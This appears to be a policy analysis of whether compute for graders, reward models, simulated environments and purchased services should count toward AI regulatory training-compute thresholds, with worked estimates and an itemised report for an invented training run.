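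Erben and colleagues want providers to report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), though their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives a slightly lower figure. Across 23 models, the hardware and architecture estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If a provider assumed 50% utilisation for Chen and colleagues' run and its architecture estimate were exact, the geometric mean would still be about four times too high.

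### Published estimates

Many public comparisons of training compute rely on Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total, along with any pretrained base models the developer used as components. It records fine-tuning in a separate column. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model probably belongs in that column, so a reader who looks only at the total may miss it.

Epoch AI's method has no separate term for reward models, judges or environments, so whether an estimate includes them depends on whether it starts from chip-hours or from parameters and tokens. For some models, Epoch AI instead estimates compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. These estimates depend on how the developers of those models counted compute, and they can't show how much of the estimated model's compute went to grading.

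These gaps are small compared with the stated uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI is 90% confident that its "confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. In the example above, leaving out the uncached judge makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.6, which is within the range for a confident estimate. The omission matters more to a developer close to a legal threshold than to someone plotting trends over many years. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a separate Epoch AI article, also notes that existing compute metrics miss some uses of compute that improve models.

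Epoch AI's power estimates cover some CPU work that its FLOP estimates don't. It multiplies GPU power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server. That ratio comes from Nvidia's DGX H100, which draws 10.2 kilowatts in total, including 5.6 for its eight GPUs. The extra 4.6 kilowatts include the server's own CPUs, but not the separate machines that run sandboxes in a setup like Amazon's.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for a full count. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about training methods or compute. Even DeepSeek's reports omit the processor time for R1-Zero and the number of judge calls for V4. Amazon's researchers gave a fuller account that included both GPU-hours and sandbox counts, but for a model far smaller than the largest current ones.

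### Comparing the texts

In the table, "not mentioned" means the text has no specific rule for the item, so a developer has to rely on the text's general wording.

| Text | Running a reward model or judge | Training one | Verifiers | Environments | Processor operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Not mentioned; general rule suggests included | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
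| Erben and colleagues | Included if it scores the current policy's rollouts | Excluded, with an exception for models that train each other | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded, because only accelerators count |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | Excluded if trained separately | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California and New York | Not mentioned; computing for reinforcement learning included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; integer operations included |
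| Illinois | Not mentioned; material modifications included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; integer operations included |
| Epoch AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

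## Whether graders and environments should be added to the total

Existing rules let developers decide how to treat much of the compute used by graders and environments. The main arguments for counting it are that rewards affect the policy's parameters much as the choice of training data does, and that developers could hide work in anything a rule exempts. The main arguments against counting it are that grading resembles evaluation, and that a larger grader doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

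Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers count all the technical costs and compute of developing a model, including evaluations and abandoned versions. They would exempt only free resources published by others and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could estimate what they can't measure, but they would have to submit an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want separate, regularly updated thresholds for cost and compute. They don't mention reward models or judges, but their rule is broad enough to cover both.

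### Choosing data and giving rewards

Suppose a developer generates 100 answers, a judge picks the best 10, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on those 10. The European Commission counts the compute for generating all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Now suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning instead, and the same judge gives the 10 answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the learner's update is proportional to:

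r₁ × g₁ + r₂ × g₂ + … + r₁₀₀ × g₁₀₀

Here r is an answer's reward and g is the parameter change that would make that answer more likely. The 90 answers with a reward of 0 add nothing to the update, so it is the same as one step of fine-tuning on the chosen 10. GRPO gives the judge even more influence, because it also makes answers that score below average less likely.

The judge does the same job in both cases. If the 90 rejected answers count because the developer needed them, the judge's compute seems to count too, because the developer needed it to choose which 10 to keep.

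But the developer also needed the compute to train the judge, which the Commission exempts. Compute therefore doesn't count toward the total just because the developer needed it, and a provider could reasonably argue that the compute to run the judge should be exempt too.

A better criterion is whether other projects could reuse the result. A trained judge can serve many runs, but its verdict on a rollout is of little use outside the run that produced the rollout. Erben and colleagues use the same criterion, so they count the compute for running a judge on the latest rollouts but usually not the compute for training it.

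The wording of the AI Act also supports counting graders and environments. Recital 111 refers to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Scoring rollouts for reinforcement learning and running a simulated user for the policy to talk to both have that purpose.

### Moving work to an exempt category

Casper and colleagues warn that developers who want a model to appear to have used little compute will find ways to exploit a narrow rule. Distillation is one way they could do this with graders. In one version, the policy writes an answer and a larger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

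A developer could call the teacher a reward model that scores every token, and the calculations would be the same. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the policy, its forward pass takes 20P per token, while generation and the learner's forward and backward passes together take 8P. If graders were exempt, relabeling the teacher would remove 71% of this stage's compute from the total.

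Exempting published models and data can also create a loophole. Casper and colleagues exempt open models and datasets that developers get free from others, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. But they suggest regulators may want to count anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. This would stop a developer from publishing its own reward model or rollouts just to exempt them.

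Developers can move only a limited amount of training work into uncounted graders. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information about an answer, so a grader can't replace pretraining. Developers also pay for the compute whether or not it counts towards the total, so they have little reason to reorganise their training unless they are close to a threshold.

Counting graders could also lead a developer near a threshold to choose a smaller judge that the policy can fool more easily. Erben and colleagues point out that thresholds push developers towards techniques that use less compute, which may discourage promising ones that use more.

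Distillation is still a good reason not to exempt all graders from the total, because a teacher that scores every token can give the student far more than one bit of information per answer.

### Grading and evaluation

The compute a judge uses to calculate a reward counts toward the total because the reward feeds into the next update. The compute it uses to mark a test does not count, since the Commission exempts evaluations, even if the software, prompt and rubric are identical.

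Evaluations that guide training without supplying rewards are much harder to classify than rewards. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models for legal and other professional work, which the developers built by further training open models. During training, they repeatedly ran a reduced set of benchmarks to check whether the model was forgetting general skills. They used the scores to control the forgetting, but never as rewards. Casper and colleagues would count such tests because repeated evaluation and retraining are part of development, but the Commission might exempt them.

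### The same verdict from a larger grader

DeepSeek graded R1-Zero's answers with rule-based programs that used no accelerator compute. Suppose a judge of the policy's size had read every answer once and always agreed with those programs. Counting the judge would have raised the run's compute by a fifth, because reading the answers would have added 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to the 10 for the rest of the step. The rewards and updates would have been the same, so the model would have been no more capable.

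The total already includes work that has no effect on the model, such as generating a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about multiplications by zero, which a network may not need in theory but the hardware still performs. Training compute measures how much work the chips did, and efficient developers get more out of the same amount.

Developers also tend to use a large judge only when the alternative is a weaker reward or none. A judge can detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which an answer matcher can't do, so the two often score the same response differently.

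The objection is strongest when the total is meant to predict what a model can do. It matters much less for a rule meant to stop developers from hiding compute.

### Shared servers and small shares

A grader's compute can be easy to measure separately, though developers might object that they can't do it. In *Thomson*, the developers reserved 32 B200 GPUs for judges throughout each stage of reinforcement learning and listed them separately in a compute table based on the Commission's hardware formula.

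| Model | Judges' compute | Share of reinforcement learning | Share of reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 13% | 5.6% |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 21% | 9.9% |

These figures are probably too high, because the developers assumed the judges' GPUs reached the same utilisation as the training GPUs, and utilisation is normally lower when GPUs generate text.

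The reported total for the large model, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, also leaves out the pretraining of Qwen3.5-397B, the open model it started from. That pretraining probably took more compute than everything in the table, and the Commission's rule on existing parameters would include it. The table has no lines for the sandboxes or for the research databases that the policy searched.

When several runs share a judge's servers, a log of tokens per run is enough to divide the compute. *It's All Training* (2026) similarly describes how developers collected every related job on their cluster and split the compute for the final synthetic text among the four models they trained on it. Splitting is sensible for calculating costs but not for a legal threshold, because each model learned from all of the text, and a developer could lower every model's total by training more models. Verdicts don't raise this problem,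 since each one belongs to a single rollout.

A grader's compute is worth including when the developer already has a figure for it, despite another objection, that graders are often too small to matter. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for Thomson-1.0-Large, the uncertainty in utilisation amounts to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP for the training GPUs, about three times the judges' compute, so adding the judges didn't make that total much more accurate. But it took only one extra line, and graders take a much larger share in some other runs. An error margin larger than the grader's compute is a good reason to accept a rough figure for the grader.

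The industry has raised a stronger version of the measurement objection for synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that they can't isolate the compute used to generate the parts they keep. The Commission kept the requirement.

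The objection is reasonable for pretraining data that many teams have collected, filtered and mixed over several years. It is much weaker for reinforcement learning, where the training system generates and scores rollouts during the run and can log each one. Since discarded samples count too, developers don't need to isolate the compute behind the ones they kept. The submission itself says that providers will need to track training compute anyway to calculate their energy use.

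### Purchased services

When a developer can't work out the compute behind a commercial judge, Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate it from context and the market price of computing power. They compare this to financial accounting, where companies estimate the fair value of assets that have no exact price.

A crude estimate is good enough for small purchases. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 GPU-hours for its experiments, 3,500 for creating tasks and environments, and $2,800 for calls to commercial models. If all of the $2,800 had paid for GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have bought 1,400 GPU-hours, about 2% of the other GPU-hours combined.

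*It's All Training* reports tokens instead. To train one helper model, its developers made 7,267 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 13.3 million tokens. Even if Gemini had a trillion active parameters, writing those tokens would have taken only 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.6% of the 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP that the paper estimates for producing the final text.

Reinforcement learning can need millions of calls, so the size of the seller's model matters much more. The seller could let the buyer calculate the compute by publishing the FLOP its model uses per million tokens. But the buyer could divide that number by two million to get the number of active parameters, which many sellers keep secret. The seller might be more willing to give the FLOP figure to a regulator in confidence.

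This uncertainty is one reason Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute. The compute behind a purchased service may be unknown, but an auditor can check the bill. A cost threshold also covers expensive work that needs little computing, such as having people write data, which uses no compute. Data from a model is cheap but can use a lot of compute.

### Graders for safety

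If grader compute counts towards the total, a developer close to a threshold may be tempted to do less safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. The exemption would have to cover the whole task, because if it covered only the safety grader, the compute used to generate the rollouts and learn from them would still count towards the threshold.

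Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because safety and capability are hard to separate, and some safety techniques also make a model more capable. One judge in *Thomson*, for example, scores answers to politically contested questions against a written set of principles and penalises the model for refusing to engage. This may make the model more balanced, but it also trains the model to answer more questions. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers can present ordinary work as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor can check.

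Separating out the safety judges' compute would also take some work, because the Thomson developers ran more than a dozen judge-based rewards on the same 32 GPUs, and only a few of those rewards concerned safety.

The incentive to cut safety training may be small for now. According to the industry submission, companies could avoid minor safety changes to stay under the EU threshold. But changing the values of Thomson's large base model took only 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute for the training that followed. An amount that small would matter only for a model almost exactly at the threshold. If developers reported safety compute on a separate line, a regulator could subtract it when the justification is convincing.

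### What the total is for

The best rule depends on what people want to do with the total.

Adding graders to the total probably does little to help predict capability. Epoch AI, writing with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further training in reasoning and more time to think about each question. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a difficult science test and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o.

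Epoch AI also notes that R1-Zero's score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. That run used no accelerator compute for grading. So a FLOP of pretraining and a FLOP of reinforcement learning can have very different effects, and a FLOP of judging may differ from both. Adding them with equal weight does not account for these differences. Epoch AI nevertheless lists reward models among the important uses of compute that current measures miss, and says researchers still know little about how each use contributes to capability.

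Lawmakers may need a compute total only to find the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for this. A broad count that includes graders and environments works well as a first filter, because a provider caught by mistake can argue its case, while a missed model may go unnoticed. But it also catches more models. Erben and colleagues already thought that 10²⁵ FLOP would catch too many and recommended 10²⁶. A regulator that starts counting graders should therefore reconsider the threshold.

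Preventing evasion calls for the broadest rule, including simulated users, teacher models and purchased services. Otherwise, developers can move work to whatever is exempt.

An estimate of cost or energy needs a separate line for CPU work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on training web agents on synthetic websites, reports about 150 CPU-hours for building the websites and about 83 GPU-hours for its experiments.

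Outsiders who want to check a developer's figure need a counting rule that matches the evidence they can get. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute rules it compares rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies for usage records, comparing hardware and architecture estimates, and looking for models that perform too well for their declared compute.

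Cloud records show chips and hours, but an estimate based on them can't separate the judge's operations from the policy's, so an inspector could check a broad total more easily than one that excludes graders. Even a broad total would be incomplete if the developer bought judging from another company, because that company's chips would not appear in the developer's records.

### An itemised report for an invented run

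An itemised report can serve all of these purposes, because readers can add up the lines they need. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. It then runs reinforcement learning with 200 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each:

- Half of the rollouts are coding tasks, which test suites grade in sandboxes.
- A judge with 200 billion active parameters grades the other 100 million, processing 20,000 tokens for each.
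- In 40 million of the judged rollouts, the same model also plays a user and processes 10,000 tokens per conversation.
- A commercial judge gives another opinion on 20 million rollouts. It processes 15,000 tokens for each and charges $3 per million tokens.
- The policy sends 20 million queries to a commercial search engine, at the price in Sun and colleagues' estimate.

The sandboxes reserve 0.11 vCPU-hours per coding rollout, as in Amazon's runs. The narrow rule counts the compute for pretraining, generation and the learner. The broad rule adds graders and simulated environments that run on accelerators, plus an estimate of the commercial judge's compute.

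| Line | Amount | Narrow rule (10²⁴ FLOP) | Broad rule (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12.5 trillion tokens | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Generation | 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learner | 2 trillion tokens | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Judge on the developer's accelerators | 2 trillion tokens | – | 0.80 |
| Simulated users on accelerators | 0.4 trillion tokens | – | 0.16 |
| Commercial judge | $900,000; 0.3 trillion tokens | – | 0.03–0.60 |
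| Commercial search | About $180,000; 20 million queries | – | No estimate |
| Sandboxes and tests | 11 million vCPU-hours | – | Separate line |
| **Total** | | **9.10** | **10.09–10.66** |

The narrow total is 9% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the broad total is 1% to 7% above it, so the developer would have to notify the Commission only under the broad rule. Both totals are far below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the US state laws.

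The range for the commercial judge assumes that its model has between 50 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Another estimate comes from the $900,000 bill, which would buy 45,000 to 180,000 hours on B200s at $5 to $20 per GPU-hour. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak, they would perform 0.04 to 0.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer should report both estimates and their assumptions.

A safety exemption could change the result. Suppose 10 million of the judged rollouts were used only to train the policy to refuse dangerous requests. Excluding the compute used to generate, judge and learn from them removes 0.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a broad total of 9.93 to 10.50 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would then be above the threshold only if the commercial judge had more than about 170 billion active parameters, and the developer doesn't know how many it has.

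The sandboxes add nothing to either total, but at Amazon's public prices they would cost $0.5 million to $1.1 million, possibly more than the commercial judge that could decide the outcome. If the threshold were based on cost, the sandboxes, the judge and the searches would all count.

The broad total would be 11% to 17% higher than the narrow one, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. If the developer declared only the narrow total, an inspector would need the itemised lines to see that the graders were missing.

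For this mix of work, the two rules can disagree only when the narrow total is between about 8.5 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This range is small because pretraining makes up most of the run. Epoch AI expects that reasoning training could soon take most of the compute in the largest models. If the whole total were reinforcement learning, with its components in the same proportions, the broad total would be 1.6 to 2 times the narrow one, and a model with a narrow total of just over 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the threshold under the broad rule.
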